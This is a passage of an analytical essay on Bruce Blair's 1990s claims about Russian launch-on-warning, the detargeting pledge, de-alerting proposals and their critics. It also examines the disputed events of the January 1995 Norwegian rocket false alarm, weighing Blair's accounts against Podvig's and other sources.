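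American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos reliably, which is one reason Podvig gives for the Soviet Union's rejection of launch on warning. By the 1990s they were accurate enough. His other reason still holds, because Russia's geography gives it too little warning time whatever missiles the United States builds. But his evidence is mostly about how Soviet planners thought before 1991, so it cannot show what the General Staff intended in 1997, when most of its mobile missiles were parked.

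Blair gave three pieces of evidence for launch on warning in the 1995 excerpts from the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in the capability since the late 1970s, its strategic exercises and training emphasized it, and the parliamentarian Alexei Arbatov had written of a Soviet strategy that "relied exclusively on the launch on warning principle".

This evidence isn't decisive. Spending on radars and satellites also fits Podvig's account, in which a warning gives leaders time to prepare their forces. An exercise in which missiles leave moments after the first simulated explosion might look very much like launch on warning to an outsider. Arbatov may have had the ambiguous Russian term in mind, but translation can't explain the whole disagreement because Blair understood the distinction. He wrote in 1995 that Russia was trying to shift to launch under attack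 and was unlikely to manage it soon.

Russian officers gave mixed accounts of how much they relied on quick launch. In June 1997 Igor Sergeyev, the new defence minister, said in an interview that Karas quotes that the rocket forces would carry out more than 90 percent of the missions in a counter-blow made while enemy missiles were "still in flight". This sounds like Blair's view, but it could equally describe launch under attack. Two months later Major General Vladimir Dvorkin, head of the rocket forces' research institute, told American specialists that Russia relied mainly on the survival of its mobile forces and not on launch on warning. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, cite this as reassurance. But Dvorkin's claim is hard to reconcile with Russia having only one or two regiments in the field. Dvorkin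 (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, later urged both presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop exercising it, which suggests that Russia did have that option.

Podvig's view was once closer to Blair's. In 2006 he wrote that Russia seemed to have the option of launching on warning in a crisis, and that this was "most certainly the primary mission" of its early warning system. In 2025 he still accepted that the Soviet system technically allowed it, though he thought it would have been extremely risky. Podvig has better evidence about what the designers intended, and Blair never proved that launch on warning was the main plan in the 1990s. But a narrower version of Blair's warning depends only on leaders being able to launch on a false alarm in a crisis, which both men accepted was possible.

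Official statements from Moscow did little at the time to clarify whether Russia planned to launch on warning. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysis, neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever said explicitly that it would prefer to retaliate after an attack. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine then listed "reliable data" on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The 2024 version added data on a massive launch of other air and space weapons, and it does not explicitly require that the attack be nuclear. Podvig accepts that this language clearly allows for launch on warning, but he cautions that Moscow may have published it to keep an attacker guessing and that it doesn't make launch on warning the preferred option. The language also appeared more than twenty years too late to settle what the General Staff planned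 in the 1990s.

### The detargeting pledge

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made the detargeting pledge in January 1994, to take effect after May of that year. Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee that heard Blair in March 1997, quoted Clinton as saying that "there is not a single Russian missile pointed at America's children" and complained that the president and his officials had made such claims more than 100 times. Two days before the hearing, Anthony Lake, Clinton's nominee to run the CIA, had told senators that detargeting had "very significantly reduced" the possibility of an accidental Russian launch.

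Blair called the steps "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". As he described it, the Russians had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in each missile's memory. The General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim every silo missile at the United States in ten seconds. Since loading targets was already part of a normal wartime launch, the pledge did not slow a deliberate strike. It also did little to reduce the danger of an accidental launch. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, perhaps Chicago or a missile silo in Montana, whereas an American one would fall into the ocean.

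Clinton's sentence may have been literally true. Lake's is much harder to defend, because detargeting changes a missile's aim but doesn't prevent its launch. The administration had already conceded much of the rest in July 1996, when Defense Secretary William Perry wrote to Congress that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting" and that American crews could quickly prepare their own missiles for launch. Even Bailey and Barish, who opposed Blair's larger programme, agreed that either side could reverse detargeting within minutes.

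Podvig judged detargeting more favorably in 2006, counting it with arms cuts among the steps that had probably reduced the danger of an unintended launch substantially, but he agreed that leaders could easily reverse it during an alarm. Its value against accidents depends mainly on whether a Russian missile really returns to its old target by itself, and Blair cited only his own research for the claim that it does. The 1997 article also states that nobody can order a Russian missile to destroy itself after launch, but Blair and Pavlov had told senators in 1991 that Soviet missiles carried explosive charges for that purpose.

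### De-alerting and its critics

Blair wanted both countries to make quick launch physically impossible. If missiles needed hours or days of preparation, leaders would have to wait out any alarm, and a rebellious officer would have no weapon ready to fire.

Blair's precedent for taking nuclear weapons off alert came from the weeks after the August 1991 coup. At the end of September, President George Bush ordered American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. The main steps took only days. A week later, Gorbachev deactivated more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep his bombers at low readiness and his rail-based missiles in garrison.

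The precedent shows that such measures can be quick and that Moscow might reciprocate. It is less useful as a model for forces that both sides meant to keep. Bailey and Barish point out that the Minuteman IIs were due for destruction anyway, so nobody had to plan for bringing them back. Gorbachev's promise about the rail missiles also took 36 missiles out of hiding, which added to the vulnerability that, in Blair's argument, drove Russia towards quick launch.

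In his March 1998 testimony Blair set three tests for a good plan. It should truly lengthen preparation time, allow adequate verification and leave each side a core force that an enemy could not destroy. He wanted the United States to move first:

- It would put the warheads of its 50 MX missiles into storage and disable all 500 Minuteman IIIs by pinning open their safety switches. It would immobilize the Minutemen more thoroughly if Russia did the same with its silo missiles.
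- It would unload four submarines due for retirement and halve the warheads on every other submarine missile, from eight to four. It would also replace the powerful W88 warheads, which threatened Russian silos, with weaker ones.
- It would keep a third of its submarines at sea instead of two-thirds, out of range of Russia, with the guidance sets removed from the missiles but stored on board. A crew would need about three days to put all 24 back.

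Five submarines with 480 warheads would remain hidden. Much of the plan aimed to ease Russia's fear of losing its silos, so that it would have less reason to fire early. In the 1997 article, Blair and colleagues proposed that Russia respond by removing some warheads, immobilizing the silo missiles it was due to retire, putting its submarines on at least 24 hours' notice and disabling its truck launchers for at least a few hours.

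Bailey and Barish doubted that anyone could verify these measures. They argued that inspectors might watch warheads go into storage but could never rule out duplicates elsewhere, and that nobody could check the state of a submarine at sea. In a crisis, the host country might treat resident inspectors as enemy agents and restrict them when they mattered most. Karas was more sympathetic to Blair's worries, but he too found no measure that convincingly met his criteria, which included verification, cost and the survival of the forces.

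Blair proposed combining several partial checks. Satellites could count submarines in port, and the inspections that the START I arms treaty already allowed could verify most measures on land. Submarines at sea could reveal their positions one at a time, and seals on their missiles would later prove that the crews had never raised their alert. These checks would eventually detect much cheating, but they would not reveal every violation on the day it happened, so his plan depended heavily on the hidden core force.

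The other main objection was that de-alerting could make a crisis worse. If both sides had taken their missiles off alert, each might hurry to restore its own first, and the one that got ahead would be tempted to strike. Bailey and Barish called this a "regeneration race". Podvig shared the concern in 2006 and blamed transparency, since each side could see the other returning missiles to alert. He proposed that both countries keep their forces off alert most of the time but hide when they were on alert, so that an attacker could never pick a safe moment. This would avoid a visible race, but neither government could verify that the other had taken its missiles off alert, which Blair required.

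Blair replied that a race would offer Russia no significant advantage, because 480 American warheads would survive whatever Russia did, and so the United States would have little reason to join in. This argument is persuasive for the United States but weaker for Russia. Under the 1997 plan, Russia would have two submarines and one or two mobile regiments in hiding, and would have much more to gain in a crisis by getting the rest of its force ready. Blair partly admitted this when he said that any sudden break-out from the arrangement would be "a much larger headache for Russia".

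Podvig also doubted partial measures. He calculated that if each side kept about 500 warheads on alert, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American attack than with the force Russia had in 2005, so Russia would still have a reason to launch quickly. Blair and his colleagues had allowed for alert forces of a few hundred warheads on each side, but only as a temporary concession to the military. According to Podvig, neither country had carried out any of the de-alerting proposals by 2006, mainly because both militaries were reluctant to change how they operated.

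## What happened in the Norwegian rocket incident, and how did Blair read it?

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a scientific rocket launched from Norway might be an American missile. Blair used the episode as his main real-world example of the danger of launch on warning, because Russia's leaders seemed to have begun the hurried procedure for it. The rocket, the notice Norway gave and President Yeltsin's boast the next day are well documented, but what happened in Moscow in the minutes after the launch is much less certain, including whether anyone activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

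### The notice, the launch and the boast

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a note announcing three rocket launches from the Andøya range between 15 January and 10 February. The note, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project has published, gave a launch window of 05:00 to 12:00 local time and listed the areas of sea where the stages would fall. It identified one rocket as a four-stage Black Brant XII, but did not mention its size or how high it would fly. Higgins (1995), in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, adds that Norway also put a notice on the international aviation network and, on the day of the launch, broadcast the details on shipping frequencies.

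The Black Brant was 21 metres long, weighed about six tons and carried instruments for studying the northern lights. It lifted off at 06:24 GMT on 25 January, headed towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km. The early warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected the rocket, and by all indications the early warning system raised an alarm.

Norway's warning letter evidently hadn't reached the radar operators. The usual explanation is that the Russian bureaucracy lost it. Podvig has suggested that someone may have registered it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or so Andøya had launched before, so the operators expected another small one. Chatham House, the London research institute, points out that the 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give notice of missile launches did not cover a scientific flight.

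That afternoon the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down an intruding rocket. It withdrew the story about an hour later, and its editor blamed a senior military source. Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have shot anything down. The Norwegians who ran the range learned of the panic when a bank called to ask whether they had caused a sudden rise in the dollar.

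The next day Yeltsin told Interfax that he had used his "black" suitcase "with the button" for the first time. He said he had linked up at once with the defence minister and the generals, and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He suggested that somebody might have wanted to test Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* noted that it was unclear whether he meant the nuclear briefcase or some other communications set.

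Yeltsin's account has other problems. He described the rocket as "not so big", though it was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya. He also said the military knew within a minute where it would land. If so, an emergency conference with the president seems unnecessary.

### How a research rocket could pass for a Trident

The best technical explanation comes from Geoffrey Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol, who compared the Black Brant's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine missile, in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The Russian radars could measure an object's height and speed but not its size, and they saw nothing until it rose above their horizon. This hid most of what made the Black Brant different:

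1. Its first two stages burned out and fell away too low for the radars to see.
2. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but momentum carried the empty casing up into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage.
3. The fourth stage, still firing, climbed much as a Trident does on its second stage.
4. The rocket then threw off its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would.

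Forden and his co-authors thought it a "near certainty" that the radar computers would raise an alarm at this sequence. They reasoned from the physics because Russia has never released the details.

Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there at high altitude could blind the Russian radars and hide a much larger attack behind it. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, argues that the combination of a Trident-like rocket and a suspicious path set off the alarm in Moscow. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, gave a simpler reason soon afterward. He said that on a different trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually less than 2,000 km from Andøya, well within that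 range.

Russian officers also had good reason to doubt that an attack was under way. Their satellite network was close to full strength in January 1995 and detected no launches from the American missile fields, so even if the rocket was meant to blind Russian radars, no attack could be seen following it. The satellites could not rule out more Trident launches, though. Forden and his co-authors suggest that this may be why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

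### Blair's accounts

In March 1997, Blair told the House that the false alarm had, for the first time in Russian history, triggered a strategic alert of the forces meant for launch on warning, an emergency conference that included the president, and the activation of the nuclear briefcases. He did not hedge these claims or name a source for them.

The Scientific American article that November was more dramatic. Blair and colleagues wrote that the separating stages had looked like several missiles, and that officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, "just a few minutes short" of the deadline for responding. They also wrote that Yeltsin's case "could order the firing" of missiles, although Blair insisted elsewhere that the briefcase only gives permission. A timeline titled "Timeline for a catastrophe" followed the real event up to an imaginary launch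 order from the Russian president, where a label marked the start of the fiction, and ended with the destruction of Washington.

By March 1998 Blair was giving a more modest account of the incident. He told Hoffman of The Washington Post that a signal had gone to the strategic forces to increase their combat readiness and that the crisis had then ended. His main concern was the confusion during the minutes when Yeltsin would have had to decide.

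Blair's working paper of July 1998 contains his boldest wording about the incident, but also shows that he was unsure how serious it was. In the main text he wrote that the command system had "started the countdown to a launch decision", and that the alarm ended "only a couple of minutes short" of the deadline. In the attached outline he listed the incident with the question "how serious?", which he didn't answer. Under that he noted "Kazbek activated; confusion; ICR alert". Kazbek is the electronic command network that includes the briefcases, and ICR presumably stands for increased combat readiness.

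Blair was most careful in the Frontline interview, from about the same time. He introduced his account of what the radar crews saw with "I believe, though I don't know for sure". He said some orders to raise readiness did go out, which meant the military took the alarm seriously. But if commanders had been convinced a Trident was on its way to Moscow, they would have sent the mobile missiles out of their garages and had bomber crews load warheads, and they did neither. He thought there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch but found its size hard to judge. He also thought the calm political setting had made the incident far less dangerous than it would have been during a crisis inside or outside Russia.

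Blair described a "strategic alert" in 1997 but a set of precautionary orders by 1998, though he still claimed that the briefcases were in use. He never said where the eight minutes came from. Yeltsin implied that the military had its answer in one minute, and a Russian government newspaper wrote in 2020 that the crisis lasted about half an hour. These estimates vary too much for anyone outside the system to say that Russia came within two minutes of a deadline.

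### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in a 1999 book quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). He argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened the briefcase in earnest, when he could have ordered an immediate launch. That argument depends on Yeltsin having opened the briefcase that day.

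Others who believed the alarm reached the briefcase were much calmer about it. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the system activated automatically all the way up to Yeltsin and returned to normal within minutes. He said the alert "reportedly" did not reach the launch teams at the missile bases. This need not contradict Blair, because an order to raise readiness could have gone to higher headquarters and stopped there. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that Russia had gone on "some sort of" alert, but not a full strategic one. Woolsey had left the agency about two weeks before the launch, so he may have been repeating what others told him.

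In the Frontline interview *alexander pikayev*, the Russian arms control specialist Alexander Pikayev said that Yeltsin had activated the briefcase only "passively", by opening it and looking at the information, and had given no order that would have enabled a launch. He thought the equipment had worked but the bureaucracy had failed. He doubted that a single missile, not clearly aimed at Russia, could have led to a mistake, but thought that five missiles on different paths towards Russia might. He also agreed with Blair that failing radars and satellites were raising the risk of a mistaken launch.

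Vladimir Dvorkin of the rocket forces' research institute told Hoffman that he saw no danger in the episode, "none at all". He argued that no leader would decide to launch, even with signs of a massive attack. Yet he later urged both presidents to give up the option of launching on warning.

Many Russians suspected that Yeltsin was exploiting the event. The army was then fighting badly in Chechnya, and the newspaper Kommersant wrote on 27 January that the rocket had been useful for a propaganda counter-offensive. Remarks by the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, supported this suspicion. He boasted that three stations had tracked the rocket, and hoped that foreign observers who had seen decline in Chechnya would take note. Some Western military observers in Moscow told Higgins that Yeltsin might have invented the story about the briefcase.

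Izvestia reported another motive in 1997. It wrote that officers at the warning station had quickly seen that the rocket was bound for Spitsbergen, but there was a plan at the time to put the missile-warning troops under the Strategic Rocket Forces. According to the newspaper's sources, the alarm was a chance to show Yeltsin how useful the warning troops were and delay the change.

### Did anyone activate the briefcase?

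The fullest account in favour comes from Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer, as Hoffman reported it. The radar operators risked a reprimand if they raised a false alarm. But they remembered Mathias Rust, the young German who flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square in 1987. This rocket could also hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula in five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the report upwards so that nobody could blame him for a disaster, and the alert then reached the briefcases of Yeltsin, Kolesnikov and the defence minister, Pavel Grachev. The three men watched the flight on their terminals and talked by telephone.

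This is a believable picture of how cautious officials behave, and Devyanin knew the equipment as well as anyone could. But Hoffman doesn't explain how Devyanin learned what happened that morning, and a designer could describe what the system should have done without having seen what it did.

Podvig came to doubt that the alarm reached Yeltsin. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that the president was "directly involved" in assessing it. On the tenth anniversary, he wrote more cautiously that how far the alarm went was disputed, though "it is believed" that it reached Yeltsin, and that the danger had been "seriously exaggerated" (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2005). In January 2020 he told Russia Matters that the alarm was "highly unlikely" to have gone that high. He found it "quite plausible" that officials had staged a scene with the nuclear briefcase for Yeltsin the next day, and rated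 the danger at three out of ten.

In his 2025 working paper, Podvig concludes that the circumstances "strongly suggest" that Yeltsin did not use the briefcase during the incident. He accepts that news of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow. His first reason for doubt is that no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that the terminals were active on 25 January.

For this he cites the report of an oral history workshop that Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of international relations, held in London for the incident's twentieth anniversary. In *The closest we came to nuclear war*, Pelopidas (2016) described the workshop as the first meeting of Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the incident, and wrote that people remembered the incident in either an "alarmist" or an "untroubled" way. Podvig does not name his sources or explain how he judged them disinterested.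 Very few people could have confirmed an activation at first hand, and most of them had reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmation is only moderate evidence against one.

Podvig's second reason is more surprising, because it comes from Blair. Podvig writes that there is "some evidence" that someone demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the incident, and his footnote cites a message from Blair dated 2 January 2014 and titled "Norway 1995". The footnote is the only known public reference to the message, and Podvig does not quote from it. Blair may have been passing on a Russian witness's account, repeating a rumour or giving his own conclusion.

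The message also may not mean that Blair had abandoned his earlier account. Officials could have shown Yeltsin the terminal on 26 January even if he had used it the day before. A demonstration could explain Yeltsin's boast only if it took place before he spoke to Interfax at the start of the Lipetsk trip, which leaves little time. Still, Blair had done much to spread the story that Yeltsin used the briefcase on 25 January, and he had no obvious reason to supply evidence against it.

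It is unclear whether Blair ever corrected the story in public. Blair and Panofsky (2007), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the 1990s fear of launch on false warning as "fully justified", but the passage concerns the general danger, and the article appeared seven years before the message.

Podvig's version is probably more likely. Yeltsin had a clear motive to exaggerate, he got other facts wrong, and a lone missile flying away from Russia was a weak reason to summon a president. But the case is far from proven, because its most striking evidence is a private message that nobody else can examine.

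### What follows for Blair's argument

If Yeltsin did use the briefcase on 25 January, a mislaid letter was enough to bring a president into a decision about nuclear war within minutes, in peacetime. That would strongly support Blair's worry about quick launch. Podvig answers that the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage, and no account of the incident suggests that they did.

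Even this version gives little support to Blair's argument about decay. The Olenegorsk radar detected a real rocket, and the satellites correctly showed no attack from American territory. The failure was in the handling of Norway's letter. Blair's better argument was about what would happen if the same mistake occurred later. Forden, Podvig and Postol pointed out that by 2000, Russian leaders would have had far less information for dismissing the alarm.

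If nobody activated the briefcase, Blair loses his only example of a false warning leading Russian leaders to begin deciding whether to launch. The incident would look more like two earlier Soviet alarms that Podvig describes. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese missile attack appeared as a real one at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, until the early warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile path used for calibration as real. Neither alarm started the procedure for a retaliatory launch, and both happened long before the decline Blair warned about.

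The readiness orders that Blair described could be genuine in either case. Podvig thinks the General Staff can probably raise the forces' readiness in a crisis before the political leaders issue any command. Officers in Moscow might therefore have sent a precautionary signal without involving Yeltsin. But the public evidence for such orders comes mainly from Blair and Woolsey, and Hoffman's report of a heightened alert rests partly on testimony to Congress that may well have been theirs.

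Blair and Podvig agree that the calm political climate helped in 1995. In a post about his working paper, published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2026), Podvig credits the command system's sound design and the assumption that an attack out of the blue is very unlikely. That assumption would be much weaker in a crisis. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, Podvig (2005) had argued that launch on warning would have become the main Soviet option in a serious crisis, because officers would then have had other reasons to believe an alarm.
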